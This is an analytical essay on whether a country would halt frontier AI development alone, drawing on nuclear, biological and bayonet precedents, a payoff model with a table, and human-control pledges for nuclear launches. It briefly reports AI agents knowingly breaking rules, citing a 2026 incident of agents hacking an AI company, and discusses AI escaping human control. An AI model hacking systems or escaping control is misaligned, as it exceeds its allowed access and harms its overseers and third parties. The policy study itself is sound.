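Hiroshima showed the world what nuclear weapons could do, but people do not agree about how dangerous AI is. McNamara reports that some experts see little hard scientific evidence that AI threatens human existence. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

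The evidence so far suggests that AI could escape human control, but it is not conclusive. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Reports also describe AI systems knowingly breaking rules, as in the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That was a real failure of control, but people could still contain it.

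The bird flu pause of 2012 is the best example of restraint before a disaster. Researchers stopped their experiments even though no modified virus had caused an outbreak. But the pause affected only a few laboratories for some months, and people already knew what influenza could do. A government could also act on warnings about AI before a disaster, but it would be asking people to give up much more to avoid a less familiar danger.

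### When the builder endangers itself

If a country could lose control of an AI system it had built, stopping might make that country safer even if its rival carried on. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, he warned that their consequences were "potentially uncontrollable", but he mainly meant the consequences of using them. The United States could have avoided most of that danger by keeping its weapons in storage. With AI, the danger may begin while developers are training or testing the system, so a country couldn't avoid it by building the system and holding it in reserve.

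States sometimes give up weapons that endanger their own people, but not always. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with one, according to CNAS. Germany benefited from this regardless of what the Allies did with their own bayonets. But the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme even after the deadly anthrax leak of 1979.

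A simple model shows when your country would be better off stopping alone. Let *p* be the chance that your country loses control of its system if it builds one, and *q* the chance that the rival loses control of its own. As in Carlsmith's example, catastrophe is worth 0, survival with your country in the lead is worth 1, and survival with the rival in the lead is worth *r*.

If an uncontrolled system harms only the country that built it, building is worth 1 − *p* and stopping is worth about *r*. You should stop when

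*r* > 1 − *p*

Now suppose an uncontrolled system would destroy everyone, and the rival will build a system whatever you do. If the two systems fail independently, building is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) and stopping is worth (1 − *q*)*r*. The rival's risk cancels out, so the condition for stopping does not change.

The answer changes if building first would let you prevent the rival from finishing its own system. Building is then worth 1 − *p*, while stopping leaves you exposed to the rival's mistakes. You should stop only when

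*r* > (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)

The table shows how high *r* must be before stopping pays.

| Chance of losing control of your system | Building first wouldn't stop the rival | Building first would stop an equally risky rival | Building first would stop a rival half as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

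If the risk of losing control of AI were 1 percent, a government would stop building it only if it hardly minded its rival leading. At 50 percent, stopping is better for a government that values a world led by its rival more than half as much as one it leads itself. But if building first would keep an equally risky rival from building, stopping is better only for a government that prefers its rival to lead. The argument that stopping is better whatever the rival does therefore holds only if the risk of losing control is high and building first would not stop the rival.

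Even then, stopping alone may not achieve much. If the rival's system threatens everyone and has a 90 percent chance of escaping control, the country that stopped still faces that risk. The two systems may also fail for the same reason, for instance because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. If they would always fail together, a halt by one country saves nobody while the other continues, although a halt by both would still help.

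Nobody knows how large *p* is. In a 2023 review quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Governments may also put *r* close to zero, in which case they would see almost no risk as high enough to justify stopping alone. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind, and compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

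### Human control of nuclear launches

Nuclear command is a test of unilateral restraint in AI itself, because several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists the main statements.

| Date | Government | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
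| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States and China | A need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2025 | China | A need for human control of all relevant weapons systems |
| February 2026 | India | Human control of decisions about nuclear weapons |
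| May 2026 | Russia | A decisive role for human involvement and judgement |

The American, British and French promise, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), didn't depend on China or Russia doing the same. China joined the United States in a similar statement more than two years later. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records the two leaders' agreement that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed this. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before.

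There is little evidence that China was following the three Western governments, although its commitment came after theirs. To have followed them, China must have planned to let AI make launch decisions and then dropped the plan because they had promised not to, and no public evidence suggests such a plan. The statement also came after a dialogue on AI between the Chinese and US governments, so diplomacy may explain it better than the Western example. It is also narrower than the Western promise, since it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information that leads to the decision.

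The three Western governments don't seem to have given up much either. Hill and Gerras (2024) point out that American leaders had already assured the public during the Cold War that a "human in the loop" would always control nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026) notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the 2022 promise begins "Consistent with long-standing policy". A leader also has a reason to keep control of these weapons whatever rivals do, because a machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake would endanger its owner first.

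The promise could be more demanding if governments read "informing" strictly. The head of American nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now integral to his command's analysis of data. Kimball worries that officials under pressure will trust a computer's advice too readily, so a person could give the final order without really being in control. The nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or begun talks about how to apply the principle. Lamberth and Scharre add that an adversary probably couldn't see limits on AI in nuclear command.

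The promises may still be useful for states that are more tempted to automate launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent, and think such systems might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. But the promises are poor evidence about slowing frontier AI, because a government that did so would be giving up something it wanted.

Amir argues that restraints of this kind are the ones worth pursuing. Each country benefits from keeping lethal force under human control even if its rivals don't, whereas he thinks a pause depends on trust. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on how dangerous frontier AI is. If the risk of losing control were high enough, and a country couldn't reduce its rival's risk by building first, it would also benefit from pausing even if its rivals didn't.

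### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She argues that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed policies to be wary of, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful.

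However, her selection favours this conclusion. She included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with nuclear history. People who think the comparison is worthless are unlikely to write a study that meets these criteria. Her review is good evidence that the analogy has several uses, but weaker evidence that its critics are wrong.

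McNamara describes critics who think the analogy distracts from designing new rules for an unprecedented technology. He thinks both sides of the debate have often taken too narrow a view, and he wants to adapt GRIT, the strategy of small reciprocal steps. Amir accepts nuclear arms control as a model for red lines and crisis channels, but not for enforcement, because AI depends on data, algorithms and talent spread across the world economy. He seems right about talent and algorithms, but he underrates how much a government could learn by monitoring large clusters of chips.

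Fujimoto and Benz defend the analogy because nuclear arms control dealt with comparably large dangers and left the longest record of hostile superpowers building trust through verification. That record is more useful for an AI treaty than for a country acting alone, since most of it comes from agreements that both sides negotiated.

Lamberth and Scharre prefer to compare military AI with the industrial technologies of a century ago. Between 1868 and 1938 the leading military powers met more than 15 times to discuss limits on new weapons, with modest results. This comparison fits AI's many civilian uses better than the nuclear one does. But submarines and gas shells could not escape their makers' control, and that is the danger that might lead a country to stop developing AI unilaterally. The industrial cases are therefore no better a guide to that danger than the nuclear ones.
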